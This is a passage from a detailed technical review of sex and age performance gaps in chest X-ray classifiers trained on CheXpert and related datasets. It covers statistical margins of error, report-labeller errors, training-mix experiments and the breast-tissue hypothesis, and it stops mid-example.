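Treating images from the same patient as independent underestimates how much two groups can differ by chance. With random groups, it produced a "significant" difference in false positive rates about half the time. In the real comparisons, resampling patients rather than treating images as independent typically made the gap expected by chance 1.44 times as large for sensitivity and 2.1 times as large for the false positive rate. For the false positive rate, this is equivalent to having less than a quarter as many independent images. The effect is probably stronger for false positives because patients usually have more images without a given finding than with it.

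Margins of error calculated from image counts in other studies are too narrow for the same reason. For the gap between women and men on consolidation in *CheXclusion*, multiplying the margin by 1.44 would raise it from about 5 to nearly 8 points. The published gap of 13.9 points would still exceed that margin, but under one reading of the paper the true difference is only half as large, which would fall within it. The adjustment is rough because 1.44 is a median over many findings and several kinds of patient group.

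Sutariya and Petersen avoided the problem by keeping only one image per patient. This is simpler but discards a lot of data. They kept 41,168 images from MIMIC-CXR, while Lotfinia and colleagues used 243,345.

### Results for women and men

The table shows how many models had a significant difference between women and men in each dataset. The number of models varies because not every dataset has labels for all 13 findings.

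| Test data | Difference in AUROC | Difference in false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| CheXpert | 0 of 117 | 55 of 117 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0 of 117 | 93 of 117 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 0 of 54 | 0 of 54 |
| PadChest | 8 of 54 | 46 of 54 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0 of 90 | 36 of 90 |

If a model produces more false positives for one sex, its scores may have shifted, or it may simply be worse for that sex. If the scores have shifted, the sex with fewer false positives should also have more missed cases. This was true of 87 of the 117 models on CheXpert and 102 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with about 59 expected if the two rates were unrelated. A simple shift doesn't fit the rates measured for the other 30 models on CheXpert, though some of these exceptions may be due to chance.

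These counts don't show whether the models miss disease more often in women than in men, because the paper doesn't report which sex had the lower sensitivity, and this may vary between findings. The counts also don't show how large the differences were. The results from the 117 models aren't independent, because the models share the same test patients and each encoder is used in 13 of them.

When the team averaged comparisons made within each hospital, the sex difference in sensitivity was significant in 28 to 43 of the 117 models, depending on whether the team also compared women and men within the same age band, the same X-ray view, or both. The difference in false positive rates was significant in 101 to 107. Differences in age or view between women and men therefore don't account for most of the shift. Differences in sensitivity may be significant less often partly because far fewer images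 have a finding than lack one, which leaves less data for testing sensitivity.

Ranking can differ between the sexes for a particular finding. On PadChest, seven of the eight significant AUROC differences were for cardiomegaly, and all seven models ranked women's images better, by 0.023 to 0.036.

Other studies also found little difference in ranking. *CLARiTy* reports AUROCs for women and men on NIH images that differ by 0.001 to 0.003. Lotfinia and colleagues reanalysed results from MEDFAIR, a 2023 benchmark of fairness in medical imaging. Its "No Finding" model for CheXpert had an AUROC difference of 0.0002 between the sexes, far below the 0.008 expected by chance.

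Still, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the models rank both sexes equally well. For a typical model, the average sex difference in AUROC within hospitals had to be about 0.035 to reach significance, even before the correction for multiple tests. In the example at the start of this section, lowering only the average score of sick patients from 1.5 to 1.3 would reduce the AUROC by that much and sensitivity from 80% to 74%, with no change in false alarms. The study could therefore have missed a real difference in ranking large enough to produce a 6-point gap in sensitivity, about the size of the average sex gap in *CheXclusion*.

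Equal AUROCs also don't guarantee that a new threshold could remove the gap. Suppose the scores of sick patients vary twice as much in one group as in the other, but both groups have an AUROC of 0.86. If the thresholds give each group a false positive rate of 5%, sensitivity could be 44% in one group and 64% in the other. Lotfinia and colleagues tested only one threshold per model, so their results don't show how the sexes would compare at other thresholds, such as those chosen using F1.

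The encoders were also frozen, whereas most CheXpert audits train the whole network. The choice of frozen encoder seems to matter little, because the team found the same overall pattern with 23 more encoders, including one with random, untrained weights. RAD-DINO, one of the original nine, had seen all of the CheXpert test images during pretraining, but the main result didn't change when the team left out the encoders with this problem.

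Fully trained networks could behave differently. Rafferty and Rajan trained one on CheXpert, and its AUROC was lower for women than for men. But Glocker and colleagues' fully trained DenseNet-121 ranked women about as well as men.

### Results for age

Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients aged under 40, 40 to 59, 60 to 79, and 80 or older. Averaged over the hospitals, the false positive rate differed significantly by age for 116 of the 117 models, and AUROC did for 64. The test accounts for the larger gap that chance produces among four groups. When the team pooled all the hospitals, sensitivity differed significantly by age for 69 models.

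A shared threshold can't explain the whole age gap, because many models are also worse at telling sick from healthy patients in some age groups. The age group with the worst performance seems to depend on the finding and the dataset. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, all the models had a much lower AUROC for older patients on "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR. Rafferty and Rajan instead found the lowest average AUROC in patients under 40 on CheXpert, as did *CLARiTy* on NIH images.

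One possible reason is that the task's difficulty changes with age. An older patient without pneumonia may have scars, an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs, which makes the image harder to tell apart from one with pneumonia. For younger patients, the cause may instead be that several diseases are rare.

An age group can also have both problems. Suppose its healthy patients score −0.3 on average and its sick patients 0.9, compared with 0 and 1.5 in group A. At the shared threshold of 0.66, the model would detect 59% of its cases, against 80% in group A. Lowering the threshold to 0.36 for this group would match group A's 25% false positive rate but raise sensitivity only to 71%. The remaining 9-point gap comes from the model's poorer ranking of this group, and a new threshold could close it only by causing more false positives.

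## How much of the gap comes from wrong labels?

Researchers have not measured how much of the gap on CheXpert comes from wrong labels. In MIMIC-CXR, which uses the same report labeller, an audit found that the "No Finding" label was about as accurate for women as for men, so misread reports probably explain little of the sex gap. The label was least accurate for patients over 80. Such errors could make a model seem to miss more disease in the oldest patients than it does, perhaps by several percentage points. These errors don't explain why models call sick young patients healthy more often than sick older patients.

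### How the report labeller goes wrong

The labeller counts a mention of a disease as positive unless one of its rules marks it as uncertain or negative. It checks for uncertainty both before and after it checks for negation. Irvin and colleagues put one uncertainty check first because the labeller would otherwise mark "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as negative.

Wording that the rules don't cover therefore tends to produce a false positive. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Stanford report that found "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture". No negation rule matched the phrase, so the labeller marked a fracture. It also marked cardiomegaly when a Boston report described a heart as "slightly larger but still within normal range". Rafferty and Rajan show a report that received a pneumonia label despite concluding "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

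The labeller can also miss a finding when the report uses a phrase that isn't on its list. It left cardiomegaly blank for "mildly enlarged heart" and for the misspelling "cariomegaly", and most audits count a blank as negative.

Some reports don't name the disease that the X-ray shows. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) describes the classic example, a report that states only "no change compared to previous". If the previous X-ray showed pneumonia, this one does too, but under the rule that Irvin and colleagues describe, it gets the "No Finding" label because the report mentions no disease. Phrases such as "unchanged appearance of the heart" cause a similar problem, because radiologists use them for both enlarged and normal hearts. The labeller marks these phrases as uncertain, and most audits then convert uncertain labels to negative.

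"No Finding" is the labeller's weakest label on Stanford reports. Irvin and colleagues compared the labeller's output with two radiologists' reading of 1,000 reports and found an F1 of 0.769 for "No Finding", against 0.85 or more for detecting mentions of every other finding. Smit and colleagues' results on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports imply an F1 of about 0.54 for "No Finding". If the labeller called 100 reports normal and 100 really were normal, an F1 of 0.54 would mean that only 54 reports were in both groups. One reason for the low scores is that a single missed or invented finding can change the label.

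*BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset* describes a labeller that combines the CheXpert program with another one. In a check of 1,000 Brazilian reports, this labeller more often labelled an abnormal report "No Finding" than missed a normal one. The paper reports that it recognised 99% of the normal reports, but that 30% of the reports it labelled "No Finding" were not normal.

### Errors in the report and limits of the image

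Even a perfect reading of the report can give a wrong label. The radiologist may have overlooked the disease or left it out of the report, or the X-ray may not show it clearly enough for anyone to tell.

In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared two sets of labels for the 500 studies in CheXpert's expert-labelled test set, both assigned by radiologists rather than a labelling program. One set came from a radiologist who read the report summaries, and the other from the majority vote of five radiologists who looked at the images. The F1 was only 0.381 for "No Finding" and between 0.42 and 0.46 for cardiomegaly, depending on how they counted uncertain mentions.

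The five radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 151 studies, but the label from the report was negative in 101 of them. Many patients in intensive care have daily X-rays, and their reports often mention an enlarged heart only if it has changed. Other reports mention it only in the detailed Findings section, which neither the radiologist nor the CheXpert labeller used.

For pleural effusion, the most common disagreement was in the opposite direction. In 65 studies, the report indicated an effusion that the five radiologists did not see. These reports often described a "decreased" or "trace residual" effusion, because their writers could compare the image with earlier ones. The five radiologists had neither the earlier images nor the patient's history, so their vote isn't necessarily more accurate than the report.

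Pneumonia is especially hard to label from X-rays because it is a clinical diagnosis, which doctors make partly from symptoms and tests. Irvin and colleagues still included it in CheXpert's labels. Oakden-Rayner writes that radiologists can rarely tell pneumonia from consolidation on an X-ray without clinical information. Relabelling the images therefore cannot fully correct errors in the pneumonia labels.

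The share of label errors that comes from the labelling program depends on which labels researchers check. When Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists disputed a CheXpert label, the original report usually supported the radiologists, which suggests that the program had misread it. But they were checking findings that the program had marked as present, so they could not discover diseases that the reports never mentioned. The comparison by Jain and colleagues could detect these omissions, which accounted for most of the errors in the cardiomegaly labels.

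### Are the labels worse for women or for older patients?

Wrong labels can lower sensitivity in both sexes without creating a gap. They usually create one only when they are more common in one group or affect its images differently.

For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the labeller had marked "No Finding", about 600 from each sex. The radiologist saw only the text, not the X-ray or other patient information, and agreed with the label for 64.1% of the reports. Agreement was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80, but did not differ significantly between women and men.

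With 600 reports per sex, the difference in agreement has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the audit rules out a large difference in this label but not a small one. The audit also tested only whether the reports were read correctly. If radiologists overlook disease more often in women (a form of annotation shift), the reports themselves would be wrong, and the audit would not detect it.

The age result doesn't necessarily mean that the labeller reads older patients' reports less well. In MIMIC-CXR, 63% of images from patients aged 18 to 40 are labelled "No Finding", compared with only 23% of those from patients over 80. Suppose the labeller recognises every normal report but also gives this label to 15% of abnormal ones, whatever the patient's age. About 90% of the young patients' "No Finding" labels would be correct, but only 41% of the old patients', because a larger share of the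 old patients' reports are abnormal, which produces more wrong labels and fewer correct ones.

A later study, *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (Santomartino et al., 2024), tested more findings and found a similar age pattern. It compared four labellers with three radiologists' reading of 692 reports from MIMIC-CXR and 3,665 from Indiana University. The CheXpert labeller got 90.2% of the labels right on the MIMIC-CXR reports and 92.6% on the Indiana reports. These figures look much better than an F1 of 0.54 partly because most reports lack most of the 14 findings, and accuracy counts each correct "absent" as a success.

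Three of the four labellers, including CheXpert's, made the most errors in patients over 80, with an average error rate of 15.8%. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4, made the most in patients aged 60 to 80, at 8.3%. Older patients' reports probably mention more diseases, which would give a labeller more chances to make mistakes. These rates combine false positives with missed findings, which affect sensitivity differently. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* reports that the researchers suggest such errors may explain biases in image models, but their study tested only the labellers.

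The 1,200-report audit also used evidence from outside the reports, comparing a model's "No Finding" scores with what happened to hospital patients across 42,877 MIMIC-CXR images. Among patients with the same score, the chance of a long hospital stay differed by age. Wrong labels could produce this pattern, but so could differences in how hospitals care for older people, and the comparison could not distinguish between these causes.

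None of these checks used CheXpert reports. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert share a labeller, but "No Finding" is on about 40% of MIMIC-CXR images and 10% of CheXpert images, and the labeller scored better on Stanford's reports. The checks found no sex difference in Boston, which makes one at Stanford less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### How unequal errors create a gap

Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 in two groups. In one group, 95% of the positive labels are correct, and in the other 80%. The model flags 80% of the images whose positive label is correct, but only 20% of those whose positive label is wrong, since these patients don't have the disease. The test counts all of them as cases:

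measured sensitivity = share correct × true sensitivity + share wrong × false positive rate

first group: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

second group: 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68

The model appears to miss more disease in the second group, by 9 points, although it treats both groups alike.

This calculation assumes that, among patients with the same true disease status, label errors are unrelated to the model's score. That assumption can easily fail, because a model that has learned the labeller's mistakes will also flag many of the wrongly labelled images. If it flagged 80% of them, measured sensitivity would be 0.80 in both groups and the label errors would have no effect on it.

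A sick patient with a negative label is left out of the sensitivity calculation. If the missed cases are a random sample of sick patients, leaving them out doesn't bias the measured sensitivity. But radiologists are more likely to miss faint disease. Suppose they report disease in 800 of 1,000 sick women, and a model detects 90% of those cases but only 40% of the other 200. Its true sensitivity is 80%, but its measured sensitivity is 90%. Labels that miss disease in women could therefore make a model look more sensitive for women than it is.

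The shares of positive labels in CheXpert give an idea of how large a gap false positives could create. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* gives these shares by sex and age. The other columns assume that the labeller finds every true case and wrongly marks 1% of the images without the finding, and that the model has the same true error rates as before:

| Finding and group | Images with the label | Positive labels that are correct | Measured sensitivity |
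|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pneumothorax, women | 8.3% | 89% | 73% |
| Pneumothorax, men | 9.0% | 90% | 74% |
| Fracture, women | 3.4% | 71% | 63% |
| Fracture, men | 4.5% | 78% | 67% |
| Pneumothorax, 18–40 | 12.5% | 93% | 76% |
| Pneumothorax, over 80 | 5.0% | 81% | 68% |

With a hypothetical 1% labeling error rate, the false gap between the sexes is under one point for pneumothorax and about 4 points for fracture, which is rarer and less evenly divided between the sexes. For pneumothorax, the false gap between the youngest and oldest adults is about 7 points. A higher error rate would widen these gaps. The same error rate creates a larger false gap by age than by sex when a finding's frequency varies more with age.

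The effect on "No Finding" is larger because so few CheXpert patients over 80 have the label. Suppose the labeller wrongly gives it to 2% of sick patients. About 92% of these labels would be correct for patients aged 18 to 40, and 47% for those over 80. A model that clears 80% of healthy patients and 20% of sick ones at every age would then seem to clear 75% of the healthy young patients and 48% of the healthy old ones. Wrong labels alone would therefore produce a 27-point gap, compared with the 60-point gap that *CheXclusion* found on this label.

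The higher underdiagnosis rate in young patients needs an explanation other than wrong labels. A sick patient wrongly labelled "No Finding" is not counted in this rate, so the labeller could inflate it only by marking healthy patients as sick. Even if it did so for 10% of healthy patients, the measured rate would rise by only about 1.5 percentage points in young CheXpert patients and by less than half a point in those over 80. Wrong "No Finding" labels in the training data would, if anything, narrow the age gap, because the model would learn to call more sick old patients healthy.

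### Planting errors in the training labels

Random errors in the training labels do less harm than one might expect, because they partly cancel out over many images. When Irvin and colleagues compared their model and its automatic labels with the radiologists' votes, the model did at least as well as the labels on four of five findings, even though they counted every uncertain label as correct. Errors that mostly affect one group don't cancel out this way.

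Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, deliberately introduced such errors by changing a random 25% of the positive labels in one group to negative. On CheXpert, this group was women in one experiment and patients aged 60 or over in another. In each experiment, they trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the original ones to distinguish images with disease from images without it, then tested all twenty on original labels.

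Their theory is that the damage from wrong labels depends on how well a network can tell the groups apart. Suppose an image has a 60% chance of showing disease and the threshold is 50%. A network that can tell the patient is a woman learns that such images from women are labelled positive only three quarters as often, or 45% of the time, so it doesn't flag her. It would still flag a man with the same signs.

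Now suppose the network cannot tell women from men, and there are equal numbers of each. It learns the average of the two rates, 52.5%, and flags both patients. If the original chance were 55%, the average would fall to 48%, and the network would miss both. Sensitivity would drop for both sexes, and an audit that measured only the gap between them would not detect the drop.

Networks can tell these groups apart very well on CheXpert, with an AUROC of 0.980 for sex and 0.920 for the two age groups. Jones and colleagues tested eleven combinations of dataset and patient characteristic, including some with photographs of skin and eyes. Where the AUROC was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy in the group with altered labels fell more as the AUROC rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected. In the experiment on sex in MIMIC-CXR, however,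 accuracy also fell significantly for men. Jones and colleagues think the network had learned a separate rule for each sex, which left it fewer images for learning the rule for men.

The experiment shows that wrong labels for women could cause a real sex gap in a chest X-ray model, but not that CheXpert's labels are worse for women. Jones and colleagues expect any bias already in the labels to be smaller than the bias they added, and real labeling errors probably affect faint disease more than obvious disease. The experiment measured accuracy, so its results don't give the size of the sensitivity gap.

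Bernhardt and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary audit might not detect such a gap, because its test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by altering only the training labels.

### Why the expert-labelled images are too few

CheXpert's expert-labelled test set avoids misread and incomplete reports, but it has too few positive cases to compare groups precisely. The 95% margin of error for a sensitivity *s* measured on *n* positive cases is:

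margin = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

With 25 cases and a sensitivity of 80%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16 / 25), or about 16 percentage points. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 96%.

Jain and colleagues give the number of positive cases for each of the commoner findings. If women have 41% of these cases and patients over 80 have 16%, which are their shares of all CheXpert images, the margins at a sensitivity of 80% are as follows:

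| Finding | Positive cases | Margin for women | Margin for the gap between women and men | Margin for patients over 80 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cardiomegaly | 151 | ±10 points | ±13 points | ±16 points |
| Pleural effusion | 104 | ±12 points | ±16 points | ±19 points |
| Edema | 78 | ±14 points | ±18 points | ±23 points |

A sex gap of 6 points, the average in *CheXclusion*, would be well within the margin of error for all three findings. Pneumonia, pneumothorax and four other findings have fewer than 50 positive cases each, so their margins would be even wider. The validation set would add only 200 patients. To measure a sex gap in effusion to within 6 points, researchers would need about 700 positive cases, or roughly 3,400 patients at the rate of effusion in the test set.

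Checking reports takes less work than relabelling images, and CheXpert's reports have been public since 2024. A radiologist could repeat the MIMIC-CXR audit on them, although this would again find only misread reports. Jain and colleagues offer a way to correct for some findings that the reports omit. They trained a labeller to predict from the report what radiologists would see in the image, and its average F1 against the panel's votes was 0.14 higher than the CheXpert labeller's. However, they trained it on the output of an image model, and if that model misses more disease in women, the new labels could contain the same error.

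## Would more women in the training data close the gap?

Adding more women to the training data would probably do little to close the sex gap on CheXpert. Networks rank women's X-rays less accurately when only a quarter of the training images are of women. But women already account for 41% of CheXpert, and some gaps persist in networks trained on women alone. The main experiments measured AUROC, so they don't directly show what happens to sensitivity. Researchers have hardly studied the same question for age on CheXpert.

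### Varying the share of women

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found only an inconsistent link between a group's share of the cases and its gap. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal and colleagues had already tested the effect of the training mix directly. Using 20 random splits of the data, they trained DenseNet-121 networks on NIH images of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% were of women, then tested each network on women and men separately.

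The team used the same number of images of each disease for both sexes. Otherwise, the network trained on men might have had more cases of pneumothorax in its training data than the one trained on women, and the team could not have separated the effect of the patients' sex from the effect of the number of cases.

Networks trained on only one sex had a lower AUROC on the other. With a 25/75 split, the average AUROC for the minority sex was significantly lower than with a balanced training set. But networks trained on a balanced set performed about as well on each sex as networks trained only on that sex.

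Larrazabal and colleagues conclude that diversity gives a network additional information. This is plausible, since networks trained on the balanced set did as well on women as those trained on the all-female set, which had twice as many women. But half the women may already have been enough, in which case more images of either sex would have added little. Training a network on half as many women and no men would distinguish between these explanations.

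The team repeated the experiment with two other network designs and on CheXpert. They report the same tendency but only summarize the CheXpert result.

The loss may also be small. Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, describe the decline that Larrazabal and colleagues found as not large. The decline was highly statistically significant, but it could still be small. The significance test treated the 20 splits as independent, although they drew on the same collection of patients, so even a slight difference could look very certain if it recurred in most splits.

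### How far this applies to CheXpert

CheXpert's split of 41% women and 59% men is milder than any imbalance in the experiment. Going from 41% to 50% women is about a third of the increase from 25% to 50%, so if AUROC rose steadily over that range, balancing CheXpert would recover about a third of the loss measured at 25%. It would probably recover less, because the benefit of adding women seems to level off by the time they make up half the data.

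Women aren't scarce in CheXpert in absolute terms either. The *CheXclusion* networks trained on roughly 72,000 images of women, whereas each CheXpert split that Larrazabal and colleagues used had 27,147 images in total.

Sensitivity also depends on more than AUROC. If scores are normally distributed and the false positive rate stays at 20%, raising the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.85 would raise sensitivity from 71% to 73%. But if all of one sex's scores shift up or down, that sex's sensitivity changes while its AUROC stays the same, and more images of women may not remove such a shift.

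If the shift comes from a difference in prevalence, collecting more X-rays of women wouldn't remove it, because the new patients would presumably have each disease about as often as the women already in the dataset. Larrazabal and colleagues eliminated the difference in prevalence by matching the number of cases, so their experiment doesn't test its effect.

### Gaps that remain when all the training images are of women

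A second experiment tested whether the gaps disappear when the disadvantaged sex supplies all the training images. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, trained networks on frontal images from CheXpert and NIH, using sets with 0, 50 or 100% women. They trained a separate ResNet50, a 50-layer network, for each disease and repeated the process with ten random splits.

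They used only one image per patient. Patients have between 1 and 89 frontal images each in CheXpert and between 1 and 184 in NIH, so a few people with many X-rays could otherwise dominate both training and testing. Every test set had equal numbers of women and men, and stayed the same when the training mix changed. Unlike Larrazabal and colleagues, they let diseases be more common in one sex than in the other, as in the full datasets.

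If the training mix were the only cause of the gaps, networks trained on images of women would work better for women, and networks trained on images of men would work better for men. Most combinations of disease and dataset did not follow this pattern. In several, AUROC was higher for the same sex regardless of the training mix. For pneumothorax on NIH, for example, it was higher for men even when all the training images were of women.

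The sex mix of the training data still mattered, a lot for some diseases. Weng and colleagues also note that *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* found balancing to be one of the more effective corrections, but they dispute that balancing would be enough.

### Pneumothorax at two hospitals

For pneumothorax on CheXpert, the gap was reversed. Classifiers performed better on women than on men at every ratio of women to men in the training data, so adding more women would be unlikely to close the gap.

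The team then trained networks on equal numbers of women and men from one hospital and tested them on images from the other. Large sex gaps in pneumothorax appeared only when the test images came from NIH, whichever dataset the network was trained on. The large gap therefore seems to depend on something about the NIH test images, such as the patients, their treatment or the labels, none of which would change with a different training mix at Stanford.

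Other models give different results on the same disease. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), networks trained on CheXpert and tested on both datasets generally had higher AUROCs for women. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports no notable difference between women and men on NIH. Its simple classifiers, attached to a model pretrained on medical images and text (MedCLIP), reached an overall AUROC of 0.839. The NIH dataset alone therefore does not explain the advantage for men, which may also depend on the model and on which images the researchers select.

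Sensitivity can also be higher in the sex with the lower AUROC. On NIH, where men had the higher AUROC in the experiment by Weng and colleagues, the *CheXclusion* networks were more sensitive to pneumothorax in women. On CheXpert, where women had the higher AUROC, the DenseNet-121 in *Risk of Bias* was very slightly less sensitive in women. These are different networks tested on different samples, so chance may account for some of the disagreement. But it would be unsafe to infer which sex has more missed cases from a gap in AUROC.

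Weng and colleagues could not identify what differed between the datasets. A year later, *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat a pneumothorax, explain much of the sex gap for this disease.

### The breast-tissue hypothesis

One proposed explanation for gaps that remain after the training data is balanced is that women's X-rays are harder to read. Breast tissue absorbs some of the radiation, which lowers the contrast of the lungs behind it. Radiologists have long known that breast shadows can make X-rays difficult to interpret.

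Ganz, Holm and Feragen (2021), in *Assessing Bias in Medical AI*, applied this idea to the pneumothorax results of Larrazabal and colleagues. The network trained only on women was the best at diagnosing women and the worst at diagnosing men, yet it still did better on men than on women. Replacing some of the women in the training set with men widened the difference. Ganz and colleagues thought a plausible biological reason was that breasts hide part of the lungs.

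If Ganz and colleagues are right, more training images of women would not restore the missing detail. They suggest putting extra resources into diagnostic tools for women, such as other imaging methods or better ways of modelling noise. They add that these improvements might help men just as much, which would leave the gap in place.

Weng and colleagues tested the hypothesis that breast tissue causes the gap by cropping out the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. If breast tissue were the main cause, the gap should have shrunk, because men would lose a clear view of the lower lungs and women only a partly obscured one. AUROC fell slightly in both sexes, and the gap remained.

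The reversal between hospitals is further evidence against the hypothesis. Women have breast tissue at both hospitals, so if it were the main cause of the pneumothorax gap, classifiers should do worse on women at both. Breast tissue could still have a smaller effect that other differences outweigh at Stanford.

The cropping test is also limited because it removes the bottom of the lungs, where fluid around the lungs (effusion) usually collects, and much of the heart, which makes an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) harder to see. Its results are therefore weaker evidence about these two conditions than about findings higher in the chest.

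Cropping at a fixed height also removes different parts of the anatomy in different people. It may leave some breast tissue in the image, or remove more lung from one sex than from the other, which could create a new gap while removing an old one. A more direct test would compare women whose breast tissue covers more of the lungs with women whose breast tissue covers less, without cropping the images.

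### Choosing one image per patient

Weng and colleagues kept one image per patient, choosing an image labelled with the disease if the patient had one. In both datasets, this gave a considerably higher AUROC than choosing each patient's image at random.

They interpret the improvement as evidence that many "No Finding" labels are wrong. Suppose a patient has ten X-rays, two of them labelled with pneumonia. A random choice picks one of the other eight four times out of five. Some of those eight may also show pneumonia but lack the label, perhaps because the report read only "no change from previous". Preferring positive images keeps all eight out of the sample.

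Label errors would produce this improvement, but other effects could too. Some of the eight images may be correctly labelled and show the patient just before the pneumonia or during recovery, when the lungs look neither healthy nor clearly diseased. Leaving them out makes the task easier. The rule also gives the network more positive images to learn from. The higher AUROC is consistent with frequent label errors but doesn't show how frequent they are.

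For pneumonia, Weng and colleagues also trained networks on images chosen by one rule and tested them on images chosen by another. The results changed little on CheXpert, but performance on NIH dropped when the test included every image of each patient. They infer that label errors are probably more common in NIH, although this comparison used a single training run.

### The same experiment with foundation models

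In a foundation model, the network that processes the image and the classifier attached to it can be trained on different patients. In *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*, Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues (2024) pretrained RayDINO on about 870,000 unlabelled X-rays of both sexes. They then trained small classifiers on labelled images of only women or only men, from CheXpert and from NIH, with 20 random splits.

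For both sexes and in both datasets, AUROC was significantly higher when the labelled training images came from patients of the same sex, even though the classifier had been pretrained on both sexes. But in the CheXpert samples, 22.5% of the women and 34.3% of the men had the "No Finding" label, so the classifiers may have adapted to a different mix of diseases as well as to different bodies.

The choice of model could matter more than the sex of the training patients. On women's images, a RayDINO classifier trained on men had an AUROC 0.011 higher than the two competing models' classifiers trained on women. With the sexes reversed, its advantage was 0.006. RayDINO was more accurate for both sexes, though its gap between same-sex and opposite-sex training was also clearer and more consistent.

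*Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* describes a similar experiment on CheXpert. For two of its four models, women's AUROC differed significantly between classifiers trained on women, on men and on both, but men's did not. This would fit the idea that women benefit more from images of their own sex. But the team trained only one classifier for each combination of model and training set, and tested it on a small set of patients.

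### Has anyone varied the age mix?

Under-representation is a more plausible explanation for the age gap than for the sex gap. Patients under 40 account for about 14% of CheXpert images, well below the 25% share at which Larrazabal and colleagues measured a drop in performance for the minority sex. But hardly any studies have varied the age mix of CheXpert training data for diagnosis models.

The closest experiment is in *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model*, which trained classifiers on CheXpert patients aged up to 35, 35 to 60, or over 60, and compared them across the age groups. For each of the four models, at least six of the nine comparisons showed a significant difference. These results are weaker than they look because the significance test treated 200 resamples of the same small test set as independent results. The experiment also measured AUROC rather than sensitivity, and didn't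 try gradual mixes, such as 10, 25 and 50% young patients. Moutakanni and colleagues also trained classifiers on single age groups, but only with MIMIC-CXR.

Meissen and colleagues gradually changed the share of each sex and age group in CheXpert training data from 0 to 100%, keeping the number of training images constant. However, they trained anomaly detectors rather than classifiers. An anomaly detector learns only from healthy images and gives a high score to anything that looks unusual. For age, they compared patients aged 31 or under with those aged 61 or over.

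The performance measure was a variant of AUROC that compares the sensitivity for all patients with the false positive rate of one group. Across CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and NIH, it rose in a nearly straight line with the group's share of the training images. Raising the share of women from 0 to 100% improved the result for women by about 0.09. At that rate, raising their share in CheXpert from 41% to 50% would improve it by less than 0.01. For young patients, going from 0 to 100% improved the result by about 0.07.

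When men and women made up equal shares of the training data, the classifiers still performed better on men in all three datasets. On CheXpert, performance was equal only when about 70% of the training images were of women. With equal shares of older and younger patients, the classifiers performed better on older patients, except in MIMIC-CXR.

But here a poorly represented group mainly gets more false alarms, because the detector has seen few healthy people from that group and gives them higher anomaly scores. Sick patients in the group would probably score higher too, so with a shared threshold the detector might miss fewer of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding young patients would make a diagnosis model more sensitive for them.

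Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues measured sensitivity as well as accuracy, but they studied COVID-19 and did not use CheXpert. They tried 11 mixes of women and men, and trained on six age ranges separately. Sex slightly affected results on two of the three tasks, and age had a small effect on all three. All the COVID-19 images came from one Spanish hospital group and the other images from an NIH collection. A network could have learned to recognise the source of an image instead of the disease, which would make the task easier and could hide the effects of age and sex.

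The remaining evidence for age is a correlation. In the audit by Rafferty and Rajan, age groups with a smaller share of the data generally had lower F1 scores:

| Dataset | Share under 40 | F1, under 40 | Share 65 and over | F1, 65 and over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CheXpert | 19.1% | 0.436 | 32.3% | 0.557 |
| NIH | 31.8% | 0.622 | 11.9% | 0.470 |
| PadChest | 6.3% | 0.339 | 62.6% | 0.702 |

However, F1 also falls when a disease is rarer. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% has an F1 of 0.62 if 20% of the images show the disease, but only 0.29 if 5% do. Young patients could therefore have a low F1 even if the model performed as well on their images as on anyone else's. Group size also does not explain why patients aged 40 to 64 had the best results in PadChest, where they made up about 31% of the images and older patients made up twice as many.

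CheXpert has enough young patients for a direct test, since it has more images of people aged 18 to 40 than there are images in any of the CheXpert splits that Larrazabal and colleagues used. Researchers could vary the share of young patients in training sets of equal size, keep the number of cases of each disease constant, and measure sensitivity for young and old patients at the same threshold.

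## Do the models rely on signs of sex, age or how the image was taken?

Chest X-ray networks probably use signs of a patient's age when they diagnose disease, but there is much less evidence that they use signs of sex. Both age and sex can usually be predicted from the networks' features. In an experiment on NIH images, networks with less information about age had smaller age gaps, mostly when age was closely linked to the disease in the training data. No one has repeated that experiment for age on CheXpert. Chest drains seem to explain much of the sex gap in AUROC for pneumothorax on CheXpert, but they would hardly affect the gap in sensitivity.

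### Containing information and using it

Suppose a network's last layer receives only two features, x₁ and x₂, and these sums give the best predictions:

disease score = x₁ + x₂

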